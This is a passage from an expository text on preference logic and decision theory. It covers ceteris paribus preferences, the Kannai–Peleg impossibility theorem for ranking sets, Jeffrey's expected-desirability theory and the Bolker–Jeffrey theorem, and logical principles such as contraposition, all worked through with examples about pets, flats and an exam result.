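Suppose now that the person will have exactly one pet. She likes dogs, but thinks that keeping one without a garden is miserable for both of them. She ranks the four possibilities as follows:

dog with garden ≻ cat with garden ≻ cat without garden ≻ dog without garden

Although this ranking is complete, it leaves her with a preferential gap between a dog and a cat, other things being equal. She ranks a dog higher if she has a garden and a cat higher if she does not. Because the selected pairs are ranked in opposite directions, neither "dog ≽ cat" nor "cat ≽ dog" is true of her.

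This gap differs from those of the cocoa drinker and the person torn between law and music. They have trouble comparing particular alternatives, whereas she can easily compare any two. Which pet she prefers depends on what home she will have, and once she knows that, she knows which pet she prefers.

The gap resembles the earlier ones in form, though, because the derived relation is another unanimity rule, with different circumstances in place of rent and walking distance. The gap also survives small improvements. A $10 voucher with the dog does not make a dog without a garden better than a cat without one, so she still has no general preference between a dog with a voucher and a cat. So if someone doesn't state a preference between two broad options, even when a small bonus is added to one, we can't conclude that there is anything she is unable to compare. We first have to check whether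 the options leave open something that matters to her.

Gaps of this kind should be common. The four possibilities have 24 strict rankings, and in 12 of them the pet that is better with a garden is worse without one. People's tastes are more regular than a random ranking, but a general preference has to hold in every selected pair. If each of 256 pairs had an independent 1% chance of being an exception, only about 8% of such preferences would have no exceptions. Gaps in the underlying ranking make gaps in general preferences more common, because a single selected pair that she cannot rank also creates one.

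One way to close the gap is to select fewer pairs. If f always selects exactly one pair, and the same pair in either order, the derived relation is complete whenever the underlying ranking is. Someone who lives in a house with a garden and says she prefers dogs, for example, may be thinking only of homes like her own. But her statement then expresses much less than it seems to, and she might have to withdraw it if she moved to a flat. She could also state two preferences, one for each kind of home, as in the conditional preference networks that computer scientists use.

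### Which properties carry over

According to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, properties such as completeness, transitivity and acyclicity (the absence of cycles of strict preference) "can be transferred" from exclusionary preferences to combinative ones. Hansson's 1996 paper examines which properties the derived relation inherits. This depends on the representation function, and small examples can show where a property is not inherited.

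Reflexivity requires everything to be at least as good as itself. The every–every rule does not preserve reflexivity, as the dog example showed, but ceteris paribus preferences do, because the alternative most similar to A is A itself, and the underlying ranking makes A at least as good as A.

Completeness does not carry over, as the example of the garden shows.

Transitivity carries over under favourable conditions. Suppose that p, q and r are simple features, such as having a dog, a cat and a rabbit, that every combination of features is available, and that we hold all the other features fixed. If a dog is at least as good as a cat, then:

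- A dog alone is at least as good as a cat alone.
- A dog and a rabbit are at least as good as a cat and a rabbit.

If a cat is at least as good as a rabbit, then:

- A cat alone is at least as good as a rabbit alone.
- A dog and a cat are at least as good as a dog and a rabbit.

To show that a dog is at least as good as a rabbit, we need to compare them both without a cat and with one. A dog alone is at least as good as a cat alone, which is at least as good as a rabbit alone. A dog and a cat are at least as good as a dog and a rabbit, which are at least as good as a cat and a rabbit. The dog is therefore at least as good as the rabbit in both cases, and the same argument works whether or not there is a garden.

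If some combinations are missing, this argument breaks down. Imagine a landlord with a house and a flat. He allows a dog or a cat in the house, and a cat or a rabbit in the flat, but never more than one animal. A tenant who would much rather live in the flat ranks the four possibilities like this:

cat in flat ≻ rabbit in flat ≻ dog in house ≻ cat in house

Suppose f selects only the most similar pairs. A dog and a cat are most alike when both are in the house, where she prefers the dog. A cat and a rabbit are most alike when both are in the flat, where she prefers the cat. A dog and a rabbit never share a home, so the only pair is a dog in the house and a rabbit in the flat, and she prefers the rabbit. She therefore prefers a dog to a cat, a cat to a rabbit, and a rabbit to a dog. These derived preferences form a cycle even though her ranking of the alternatives is complete and transitive.

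The landlord could not use this cycle as a money pump, because any trade would be between two of the four possibilities, and the tenant ranks those consistently. The cycle arises because the preference for the rabbit is really a preference for the flat. Doyle and Wellman discuss a similar problem with missing combinations, and suggest including enough alternatives, "real or fictitious", for transitivity to work. If we ask the tenant to imagine a dog in the flat and a rabbit in the house, we can compare all three animals in the same home and the cycle disappears.

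In Doyle and Wellman's system, transitivity can fail even when the ranking of alternatives is complete. They compare "p without q" with "q without p", but do not use Hansson's repair for cases in which one of these is impossible. Having a dog without having a pet is impossible, so there are no pairs to compare for "a dog" and "a pet", and the two count as equally good. The same holds for "a cat" and "a pet". For someone who prefers dogs to cats, a cat is therefore as good as a pet and a pet is as good as a dog, but a cat is not as good as a dog. Hansson's repair removes these automatic ties.

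### Preferences that guide a choice between sets

Ceteris paribus preferences are often bad guides to what to do. A buyer who prefers round tables to square ones, other things being equal, may have to choose between a shop that sells only round tables and one that sells only square ones. If the round tables all cost twice as much, she may do better in the shop with square tables. Her preference applies to tables at the same price, but when she chooses a shop, she chooses a whole set of tables at their actual prices.

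Hansson (2001), in *Decision-Guiding Combinative Preferences*, gives another account of choices like this. People with limited time and attention often choose first between groups of alternatives and only later within a group, so they need preferences between sets. Hansson distinguishes a prognostic approach, which tries to predict which member of each set will come about, from an agnostic approach, which treats this as completely open.

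Suppose the tenant can register with only one of two letting agents. The northern agent has two flats, which the tenant values at 9 and 1, and the southern agent has one, which she values at 4. She does not know which of the northern flats she would get.

On the prognostic approach, she weights the value of each flat by how likely she is to get it. If the two northern flats are equally likely, the northern agent is worth 5 to her, and she prefers him. If she has only a 20% chance of getting the better flat, he is worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and she prefers the southern agent. Jeffrey's theory generalises this method to all propositions.

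The weights require more information than a ranking contains. The numbers 9, 4 and 1 give the same order as 9, 6 and 1, but with the second set the southern agent would be better even if the northern flats were equally likely. So the prognostic approach can't derive preferences between sets from exclusionary preferences alone, unless the alternatives include lotteries from which we can work out how much better one flat is than another.

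The agnostic approach needs only the ranking. The relations Hansson studies for it include what he calls extremal preferences, which depend on the best and worst members of each set. A cautious tenant compares the worst flats and chooses the southern agent, while a hopeful one compares the best flats and chooses the northern agent. A tenant who requires both comparisons to agree, as in the Egli–Milner order, has a gap between the agents.

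The sensible comparison depends on who will choose from the set. If the tenant can take whichever northern flat she likes, she will take the better one, so she should compare the best flats. On the prognostic approach, she would reach the same conclusion by predicting her own choice. If the landlord will decide, and she thinks he wants to get rid of his worst flat, she should compare the worst ones. The agnostic approach is meant for cases where she has no such information, and what she should do in those cases is much less clear.

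### The Kannai–Peleg theorem

In 1984, the mathematicians Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg showed that a few modest conditions on preferences between sets are inconsistent. Suppose someone has a complete and transitive ranking of single alternatives, with no ties. She wants to extend it to a complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets of alternatives. The ranking of sets should meet two further conditions:

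- Dominance: adding an alternative that is better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- Independence: if one set is better than another, then adding the same new alternative to both does not reverse their order, though it may make them equal.

Kannai and Peleg proved that no ranking meets these conditions if there are six or more alternatives.

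Take six flats numbered from 1 to 6, where 6 is the best, and write {2, 5} for an agent's list that contains flats 2 and 5. The proof has four steps:

1. Only the best and worst flats on a list matter. For example, {5} is better than {3, 5} by dominance, so adding flat 2 to both makes {2, 5} at least as good as {2, 3, 5}. Similarly, {2, 3} is better than {2}, so adding flat 5 makes {2, 3, 5} at least as good as {2, 5}. The two lists are therefore equally good.
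2. Suppose that {4} were better than {2, 5}. Adding flat 1 to both would make {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}, which is as good as {1, 4, 5} by step 1. But {1, 4, 5} is better than {1, 4} by dominance, so {4} cannot be better than {2, 5}.
3. By completeness, {2, 5} is then at least as good as {4}. Dominance makes {4} better than {3, 4}, and {3, 4} better than {3}. So {2, 5} is better than {3}.
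4. Adding flat 6 to both makes {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}. By step 1, {2, 5, 6} is as good as {2, 3, 6}. But dominance makes {2, 3, 6} worse than {3, 6}, which is a contradiction.

With five flats, a suitable ranking still exists. One example is {5} ≻ {4, 5} ≻ {3, 5} ≻ {2, 5} ≻ {1, 5} ≻ {4} ≻ {3, 4} ≻ {2, 4} ∼ {3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 4} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1}. Every list of three or more flats is as good as the pair of its best and worst flats.

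### Ways around the theorem

The proof uses the completeness of the ranking of sets only once, in step 3. Without completeness, the tenant can leave {4} and {2, 5} unranked relative to each other, and the contradiction does not arise. The remaining conditions are consistent, because the Egli–Milner order is transitive and satisfies both dominance and independence. Under this order, one list is at least as good as another exactly when its best flat is at least as good as the other's best and its worst is at least as good as the other's worst. In 1989, the economist Walter Bossert dropped completeness and axiomatically characterised an incomplete relation of this kind.

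Suppose we strengthen independence to require that a strictly better list remain strictly better after the same flat is added to both lists. Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik showed, also in 1984, that this stronger condition conflicts with dominance as soon as there are three alternatives, even without completeness. The conflict arises in Step 1, because adding flat 2 would now make {2, 5} strictly better than {2, 3, 5}, while adding flat 5 would make {2, 3, 5} strictly better than {2, 5}.

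We could instead keep completeness and give up independence. A cautious tenant might rank lists by their worst flat and use the best flat only to break ties. Bossert, Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu gave axioms for this rule in 2000. The rule ranks {4} above {2, 5}, because flat 4 is better than flat 2. If we add flat 1 to both, the lists have the same worst flat, and {1, 2, 5} ranks above {1, 4} because flat 5 is better than flat 4. This reversal seems reasonable, because she preferred {4} for guaranteeing her a decent flat, and adding flat 1 removes that guarantee. Ranking lists by their average value can also violate independence. If every flat on a list is equally likely and we use the numbers 1 to 6 as values, {4} averages 4 and {2, 5} averages 3.5, but {1, 4} averages 2.5 and {1, 2, 5} about 2.7.

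Independence is therefore less compelling than it looks, and the theorem does not show that every reasonable way of ranking sets must leave gaps. But the rules that avoid gaps add something to the original ranking, such as caution or a set of probabilities. A tenant who has only her ranking of the flats, and no view about which one she will get, has no basis for weighing a better best flat in one set against a better worst flat in another.

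She can also avoid the theorem by ranking fewer sets. Jan Maly, Mirosław Truszczyński and Stefan Woltran studied this in 2019 for collections of sets that form connected parts of a network. Suppose that each agent's list contains only flats next to each other in the tenant's ranking, such as {3, 4} or {2, 3, 4}. She can then rank the lists by averaging the numbers of each list's best and worst flats. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies dominance and independence wherever the enlarged lists are also in the collection. The theorem's proof no longer works because it relies on lists like {2, 5}, which skip the flats in between.

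Few other combinations of plausible conditions are consistent. In 2011, Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss used a computer to search through combinations of 20 principles for ranking sets and found 84 impossibility theorems.

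## Jeffrey's ranking of propositions by expected value

To average the values of the flats on a letting agent's list, the tenant had to judge how good each flat was and how likely she was to get it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey based a decision theory on such averages in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out axioms for it. The theory compares propositions, which can overlap, so its preferences are combinative. They are normally complete, because each proposition gets a single number.

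### Averaging over the ways a proposition can be true

Jeffrey treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. An agent ranks "she quits smoking", "it will be sunny tomorrow" and "she has a dog" in a single ranking, whether or not she can control them. As Jeffrey remarks in *Decision*, a later account of the theory, you can prefer a sunny day to a rainy one even though you know you cannot affect the weather.

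The desirability of a proposition A is the average value of the ways in which A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that A is true. If w₁, w₂ and so on are these mutually exclusive ways, then:

des(A) = P(w₁ | A) × des(w₁) + P(w₂ | A) × des(w₂) + …

The agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when des(A) is at least as great as des(B). Suppose a woman values having both a dog and a cat at 10, only a dog at 8, only a cat at 6 and neither at 0. Between January and June, she changes her mind about how likely each possibility is, but not about how good it would be.

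| | Value | Probability in January | Probability in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pets | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dog only | 8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat only | 6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Desirability of "dog" | | 8.67 | 9 |
| Desirability of "cat" | | 8 | 9.43 |

In January, if she has a dog, there is a 1/3 chance that she also has a cat, so a dog is worth 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 8 = 8.67. If she has a cat, there is a 1/2 chance that she also has a dog, so a cat is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 6 = 8. By June, if she has a cat, the chance that she also has a dog has risen to 6/7, so a cat is worth 6/7 × 10 + 1/7 × 6 = 9.43. If she has a dog, the chance that she also has a cat is 1/2, so a dog is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 8 = 9.

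She therefore prefers a dog in January and a cat in June, although she ranks the four possibilities in the same order in both months. None of the rules that use only a ranking can produce this reversal. The sizes of the values matter too. If we keep the January probabilities and lower the value of "dog only" from 8 to 6.5, the order of the four possibilities does not change, but a dog is now worth only 7.67, so she prefers a cat.

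Averaging also fills the gap in preferences that depended on having a garden. Suppose the woman who prefers a dog only if she has a garden values a dog with a garden at 10, a cat with a garden at 8, a cat without one at 6 and a dog without one at 2. If the chance of a garden is g whichever pet she has, a dog has an expected value of 2 + 8g and a cat 6 + 2g. She prefers a dog if g is above 2/3 and a cat if it is below, and she is indifferent if g is exactly 2/3.

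Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, emphasises that the average is the same however we divide up the possibilities, which he calls partition invariance. Suppose we split "dog only" into homes with a garden, worth 9, and homes without one, worth 5, and that homes with a garden are three times as likely. The desirability of "dog only" is still 8. Joyce argues that every reasonable theory of choice needs this property, because the options people consider in real life always leave open some things they care about.

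Nicholas Rescher used a simpler average in 1966 and 1967, giving equal weight to every possible world in which a proposition is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference logic describes this work as the first semantics for the subject. On the four possibilities above, a dog scores 9 and a cat 8. Rescher's second measure subtracts the average for "not p" from the average for p, which gives a dog 9 − 3 = 6 and a cat 8 − 4 = 4.

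Equal weights need no probabilities, but the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose we distinguish four breeds of dog, all equally good. There are now four ways to have both pets, four ways to have only a dog, and one way to have only a cat. A dog still scores 9, but a cat now scores (4 × 10 + 6) / 5 = 9.2, so her preference has reversed because we described dogs in more detail. Under Jeffrey's formula, the four breeds would share the probability that "dog" already had, and the scores would not change.

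### The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem

The calculations so far start from probabilities and values. Bolker showed how to start from preferences instead and derive both. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the axioms:

- Ordering: the agent's preferences over the propositions are complete and transitive.
- Continuity: a technical condition that excludes jumps in the ranking.
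- Averaging: suppose A and B cannot both be true. If A ≻ B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. If A ∼ B, then "A or B" is exactly as good as each.
- Impartiality: a condition that allows us to compare probabilities, explained below.

The ranking includes every proposition in the set except the impossible one. Bolker also assumes that the set is atomless, meaning that every possible proposition in it divides into more specific ones. Broome illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might or might not get cramp, and if she does, she might or might not drown. Such a set contains no final outcomes of the kind that Gustafsson describes, so the axioms apply directly to combinative preferences, which are not derived from a ranking of exclusive alternatives. The four possibilities in the pet example are a simplification, since each could be divided further.

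Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers mixtures at any odds. The probabilities the agent already gives to A and B fix the odds in "A or B", so she never has to imagine a gamble in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage, and it partly answers Aumann's complaint about hypothetical choices. But completeness is still very demanding, because an atomless set is infinite.

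The Impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether an agent considers two equally good, incompatible propositions, A and B, equally likely. We combine each with a third proposition, C, that is better or worse than they are. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she considers A and B equally likely. For example, suppose A and B are worth 8, C is worth 2, and A and C each have a probability of 0.2. Then "A or C" is worth 5. "B or C" is also worth 5 if B has a probability of 0.2, but it is worth 6 if B has a probability of 0.4. The axiom requires that the result of the test be the same whichever C we use.

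Broome admits that this explanation is unsatisfactory, because the test makes sense only if the agent already values propositions by averaging, which is what the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's theory has an axiom with the same defect. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that the theory needs impartiality because averaging alone admits too many preference relations. Impartiality leaves only those that come from a probability function and a desirability function.

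If preferences satisfy all the axioms, the theorem guarantees a probability function P and a second function v such that A ≽ B exactly when v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B). Both functions are additive over incompatible propositions, and v(A)/P(A) is the desirability of A. In January, for example, v("dog") is 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 and P("dog") is 0.3, so the desirability of "dog" is again about 8.67.

These functions are not unique, and the probabilities can vary as well as the values. The table gives the January numbers beside another assignment that fits the same preferences.

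| | January probability | January value | Other probability | Other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pets | 0.1 | 10 | 0.168 | 10 |
| Dog only | 0.2 | 8 | 0.296 | 9.08 |
| Cat only | 0.1 | 6 | 0.128 | 7.88 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0.408 | 0 |
| "Dog" | 0.3 | 8.67 | 0.464 | 9.41 |
| "Cat" | 0.2 | 8 | 0.296 | 9.08 |

We get the other probabilities by multiplying each January probability by 0.68 + 0.1 × des, where des is the proposition's January value. Each new value is 1.68 × des / (0.68 + 0.1 × des), which rises whenever des rises, so the ranking stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from her preferences whether she thinks she has a 60% or a 41% chance of ending up with no pet.

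Preferences determine the probabilities only if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Joyce thinks rational agents should never have such preferences. He does not regard the resulting lack of uniqueness as a serious problem, because we can also ask the agent about her beliefs. If she says she is more likely to have no pet than to have one, we can exclude the second assignment. Joyce proved that her preferences and a suitable ranking of propositions by confidence together determine a single probability function.

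### The objection that desirability is only the value of news

According to Joyce, to prefer A to B in Jeffrey's sense is to prefer learning that A is true to learning that B is true. Jeffrey's book has a section called "Preference between News Items". The obvious objection is that people who say they prefer dogs to cats are not comparing news. In June, the woman would still choose a dog if she could have only one pet. Learning that she will have a cat is better news only because it is a sign that she will have a dog too.

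Jeffrey can reply that his theory can also express the ordinary statement, by comparing "a dog and no cat", worth 8, with "a cat and no dog", worth 6. These values are the same in January and June. The comparison of news can seem odder than it is because of how people pass news on. If her partner messages her "we have a dog", she will probably infer that they have no cat, since he would have mentioned one. But the desirability of a dog is conditional only on her having one, not on somebody telling her so.

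This reply does not cover every case. In *Decision*, Jeffrey discusses a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s. On this hypothesis, a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A smoker might believe this and think there is a 30% chance that she has the gene.

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
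| Chance that she continues to smoke | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that she gets cancer | 20% | 1% |

Given that she continues, the chance that she has the gene rises from 30% to about 44%, and her chance of cancer is 9.3%. Given that she quits, the chance that she has the gene falls to about 8%, and her chance of cancer is 2.5%. In Jeffrey's example, this makes quitting more desirable by 1.8 units. But continuing would be better by 4.2 units if she knew that she had the gene, and by 4.96 if she knew that she did not. Quitting is good news, but it would deprive her of a pleasure without improving her health. The "p without q" translation does not change the ranking, because quitting and continuing already exclude each other.

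A ceteris paribus comparison gives the sensible answer here, since she prefers smoking when her genes and her health are held fixed. But it gives the same answer for someone who correctly believes that smoking causes cancer, because she too would rather smoke if her health were the same either way. When we ask whether a feature is worth having, we usually want to count its effects and ignore whatever it merely indicates. Jeffrey's average also counts what the feature indicates, while a strict ceteris paribus comparison leaves out even the effects.

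Jeffrey himself responds that the smoker does not face a real decision. If her genes have already settled her chances of quitting, she is finding out what she will do instead of choosing it, and she can reasonably hope to find that she will quit. He argues that in a genuine decision, the probability of each result given each act stays fixed while the agent makes up her mind. This may be right about a smoker whose genes determine her odds, but it is harder to accept when someone can plainly perform either act.

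Broome's defence is more convincing. He distinguishes what an agent should choose from what would be better for her, and takes Jeffrey's theory to be about the second. His example is a game between two selfish twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one acts nastily, she gets 7 and her sister gets nothing. Each twin gets more by acting nastily, whatever the other does, so each should act nastily. But a twin who learned that she was going to act nicely would have good reason to be pleased, because her sister would probably do the same.

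Joyce goes further and argues that all value is news value from some point of view. Causal decision theory, which tells agents to consider only what their acts would bring about, can use Jeffrey's formula with different probabilities. The smoker asks how likely cancer would be if she were to quit, rather than how likely it is given the news that she quits. On Fisher's hypothesis, that probability is 6.7% whatever she does, and continuing to smoke has the higher expected value by about 4.7.

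Joyce saves the formula but concedes much of the objection. We can turn the value of news into a preference for a feature only if we know what the feature causes, and Joyce holds that ordinary conditional probabilities do not contain this information. The news reading seems right as it stands for things nobody is choosing, such as tomorrow's weather or which relatives will visit.

### Incomplete versions

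Jeffrey did not think that real people have complete preferences. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), calls our actual rankings fragmentary and gives an example with two fragments, from best to worst:

- A and B (equally good), then W, then not-A and not-B (equally good).
- C, then D, then W, then not-C, then not-D.

W is a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "she has a dog or she doesn't". We can infer some of the person's beliefs from these fragments. The value of W is a weighted average of the values of C and not-C, and also of D and not-D. C is further above W than D is, and not-C is not as far below W as not-D is. C must therefore have less weight in its average than D has in its own, so she considers C less likely than D. Similar reasoning shows that she considers A and B equally likely. But she has no preference between A and C.

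Jeffrey represents her beliefs by the set of all probability functions that fit these two conclusions. He compares each function in the set to the complete and consistent theories that logicians study, which no human could believe in full.

Joyce uses a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one desirability function. A pair fits the agent's preferences if it makes X at least as desirable as Y whenever she weakly prefers X to Y. The converse need not hold, so a single pair resembles Aumann's one-way utility. Her preferences are rational only if at least one pair fits them. On this approach, her ranking can be incomplete, but it must be possible to extend it to a complete one that satisfies Bolker's axioms. If we count only the comparisons on which every pair agrees, her ranking has a gap wherever two pairs put two propositions in opposite orders. Richard Bradley has also developed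 a version of Jeffrey's theory for people with incomplete attitudes.

Such gaps arise easily when propositions overlap. Jeffrey points out that someone who gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8 is not committed to any exact probability for both, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose the woman is sure she has a 0.3 chance of a dog and a 0.2 chance of a cat, as in January, but has no idea how likely she is to have both.

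| Probability of both pets | Desirability of "dog" | Desirability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 8.67 | 8 |
| 0.15 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 9.33 | 10 |

She has an exact value for each of the four possibilities and an exact probability for each pet, but she still has no preference between a dog and a cat. Making a dog worth 0.1 more would not give her one, because a dog would still be worth less than a cat in the bottom row. She could also lack a preference because of her tastes. If she knew the January probabilities but could not say whether "dog only" was worth 8 or 6.5, a dog would be worth either 8.67 or 7.67, and a cat would be worth 8.

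This gap is independent of the gaps in ceteris paribus preferences. The woman in the table prefers a dog without a cat to a cat without a dog in every row, so she prefers a dog, other things being equal. The woman with the garden has no such general preference, but if she has exact probabilities and values, Jeffrey's theory ranks the two pets for her.

It also differs from the lack of uniqueness in Bolker's theorem, which a comment on the online essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes as a built-in form of imprecision. The two assignments that fit the January preferences give different probabilities but rank every pair of propositions the same way, so they create no gaps in the ranking. Hájek's *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* adds that if everyone's desirabilities have limits, the theorem makes everyone's probabilities imprecise, even those of an ideally precise agent. The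 lack of uniqueness therefore can't explain what is distinctive about human indecision.

Finally, the pairs may agree on a comparison that the agent has never made. Suppose she prefers having only a dog to having only a cat, but has never thought about having exactly one pet. By averaging, every pair that reflects this preference ranks "exactly one pet" between the other two. Her missing comparison is uniquely resolvable because her other preferences determine the answer. The comparison between having a dog and having a cat is multiply resolvable until she forms a view about how likely she is to have both.

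## Logical principles for overlapping outcomes

A list of flats does not include "not flat b", so we cannot ask how a preference for flat b over flat c affects the comparison between their negations. When the relata are propositions, we can, and principles about "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) become possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences lists several and notes that some are controversial. Three of them are:

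- Contraposition: if p ≻ q, then ¬q ≻ ¬p. If a dog is better than a cat, then having no cat is better than having no dog.
- Disjunctive interpolation: if p ≽ q, then p ≽ (p ∨ q) ≽ q. "A dog or a cat" is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the other.
- Disjunctive distribution: (p ∨ q) ≽ r exactly when p ≽ r and q ≽ r, and p ≽ (q ∨ r) exactly when p ≽ q and p ≽ r. "A dog or a cat" is at least as good as a rabbit exactly when each of them is.

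All three principles sound reasonable, but none of the rules described so far for comparing propositions satisfies all of them. Most of the tests below use the example of a student waiting for an exam result.

| Result | Probability | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ordinary pass | 0.8 | 9 |
| Fail | 0.1 | 0 |

### Contraposition

If "p is better than q" means that p without q is better than q without p, contraposition follows in two lines:

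1. "p ≻ q" means (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p).
2. "¬q ≻ ¬p" means (¬q ∧ ¬¬p) ≻ (¬p ∧ ¬¬q), which is (p ∧ ¬q) ≻ (q ∧ ¬p) again.

The two statements make the same comparison, so nobody can accept one and reject the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference logic, contraposition is a theorem of Halldén's Theory A, which includes the translation as a postulate. In Theory B, the relata may contain "not" but neither "and" nor "or", so the translation cannot be written, and Halldén made contraposition a postulate.

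Under Jeffrey's averaging formula, contraposition fails. The student prefers a distinction, worth 10, to an ordinary pass, worth 9. But now compare the negations:

- "No distinction" leaves a pass or a fail, worth (0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.9 = 8.
- "No ordinary pass" leaves a distinction or a fail, worth (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = 5.

She would therefore rather learn that she has no distinction than that she has no ordinary pass. This preference is sensible because she hardly expected a distinction, so ruling it out lowers her prospects only slightly, whereas ruling out an ordinary pass leaves her with an even chance of having failed.

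Some algebra shows when contraposition is safe. Let m be the value of her situation before she learns anything, which is 8.2. Then:

des(¬p) = m − [P(p) / (1 − P(p))] × (des(p) − m)

Learning that p is false moves her expectations away from p, and the move is larger when p was more likely. A distinction is 1.8 better than m, but its odds are 1 to 9, so ruling it out lowers her expectations by 0.2. An ordinary pass is 0.8 better than m, and its odds are 4 to 1, so ruling it out lowers them by 3.2. If p and q are equally likely, their odds are the same and contraposition holds. It also holds whenever one of them is better than m and the other is worse. Many everyday examples meet one of these conditions, which may be why contraposition seems obvious.

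The same condition explains a claim about Rescher's measures, which give every possible world equal weight. Cvetković (1994), in *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems*, reports that these measures offer no support to philosophers who reject contraposition. The claim is true for simple, independent features such as having a dog or having a garden, because each holds in exactly half of the possible combinations, but it is false for Rescher's first measure, the plain average, when propositions hold in different numbers of worlds. In the student example, if there are ten equally weighted worlds, with one distinction, eight ordinary passes and one fail, the negations are again worth 8 and 5.

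Rescher's second measure, which subtracts the average for "not p" from the average for p, always satisfies contraposition, because negating a proposition only reverses the sign of its score. But it scores a distinction at 10 − 8 = 2 and an ordinary pass at 9 − 5 = 4, which implies that the student prefers the ordinary pass.

Hansson's repair to the "p without q" translation, which drops the "without" clause when it would make one of the compared outcomes impossible, creates another exception to contraposition. Consider someone who likes dogs best, then other pets, then having no pet. "A dog is better than a pet" is true of her, because the repaired translation compares a dog with other pets. The contrapositive is "having no pet is better than having no dog". Here "no dog" becomes "a pet, but no dog", so the sentence means that having no pet is better than having a pet other than a dog, which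 she denies. Contraposition therefore holds under the repaired translation only if neither proposition entails the other. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, Hansson obtained both positive and negative results about such principles and used examples to argue that both fit our intuitions.

### Disjunctive interpolation

Averaging satisfies interpolation when the two propositions exclude each other. "A distinction or an ordinary pass" is worth (0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 9) / 0.9, or about 9.1, which lies between 9 and 10. Bolker's averaging axiom requires interpolation in such cases, with the value strictly between the two when one proposition is better than the other.

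Interpolation can fail for overlapping propositions. Suppose a contestant will receive one of three boxes at random. The middle box contains $9 and the other two are empty.

| Proposition | Possible prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| p: she gets the left or the middle box | $0, $9 | $4.50 |
| q: she gets the middle or the right box | $9, $0 | $4.50 |
| p or q: she gets one of the three boxes | $0, $9, $0 | $3 |

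Since p and q are equally good, interpolation requires "p or q" to be exactly as good as each of them, but "p or q" is worse. The middle box raises the averages for both p and q, but it counts only once in "p or q", alongside two empty boxes. If the outer boxes each held $9 and the middle one were empty, "p or q" would be worth $6 and would be better than both.

Comparing best alternatives satisfies interpolation even when propositions overlap, because the best way for "p or q" to be true is the best way for p or the best way for q. Comparing worst alternatives satisfies it for a similar reason. The every–every rule violates interpolation. Under this rule, "she passes", which covers the distinction and the ordinary pass, is at least as good as "she fails" but not at least as good as "she passes or fails", because an ordinary pass is worse than a distinction.

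The repaired "p without q" translation satisfies interpolation for exclusive propositions but not for all overlapping ones. Someone who ranks dog only ≻ cat only ≻ both prefers a dog to a cat, so interpolation requires "a dog" to be at least as good as "a dog or a cat". The repaired translation compares her dog alternatives, "dog only" and "both", with "cat only". The requirement fails because she ranks "both" below "cat only".

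Contraposition and the strict form of interpolation are incompatible, whatever numbers we choose. The conflict requires only that the student prefers a distinction to an ordinary pass and an ordinary pass to a fail, and that there are no other results.

1. By interpolation, a distinction is better than "a distinction or an ordinary pass".
2. By contraposition, "neither a distinction nor an ordinary pass" is better than "no distinction". In other words, a fail is better than "an ordinary pass or a fail".
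3. But she prefers an ordinary pass to a fail, so by interpolation "an ordinary pass or a fail" is better than a fail. This contradicts line 2.

A defender of contraposition could restrict it, as Hansson's repair does, to pairs of propositions where neither entails the other. Line 2 would then no longer follow, because a distinction entails "a distinction or an ordinary pass". But the restricted principle would still conflict with averaging, because contraposition already failed for a distinction and an ordinary pass, and neither of these entails the other.

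### Disjunctive distribution

Everyday speech gives distribution some support. If a guest says she would rather have tea or coffee than juice, we assume she likes each better than juice. The every–every rule also supports distribution, because every way of having tea or coffee is at least as good as every way of having juice exactly when the same is true of tea and of coffee separately.

Yet distribution is much stronger than it looks. If every proposition is at least as good as itself, it makes any two propositions equally good:

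1. (p ∨ q) ≽ (p ∨ q), because the two sides are the same.
2. Distributing the "or" on the left gives p ≽ (p ∨ q) and q ≽ (p ∨ q).
3. Distributing the "or" on the right gives p ≽ q and q ≽ p.

The student would have to regard a distinction and a fail as equally good. The every–every rule avoids this only because it violates line 1, which is a serious flaw in a relation that is supposed to mean "at least as good as".

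Half of the principle can hold without the other. Someone who compares worst alternatives can distribute an "or" on the left but not on the right, since the worst member of "p or q" is at least as good as the worst member of r only if the worst members of p and q both are. Someone who compares best alternatives can distribute an "or" only on the right.

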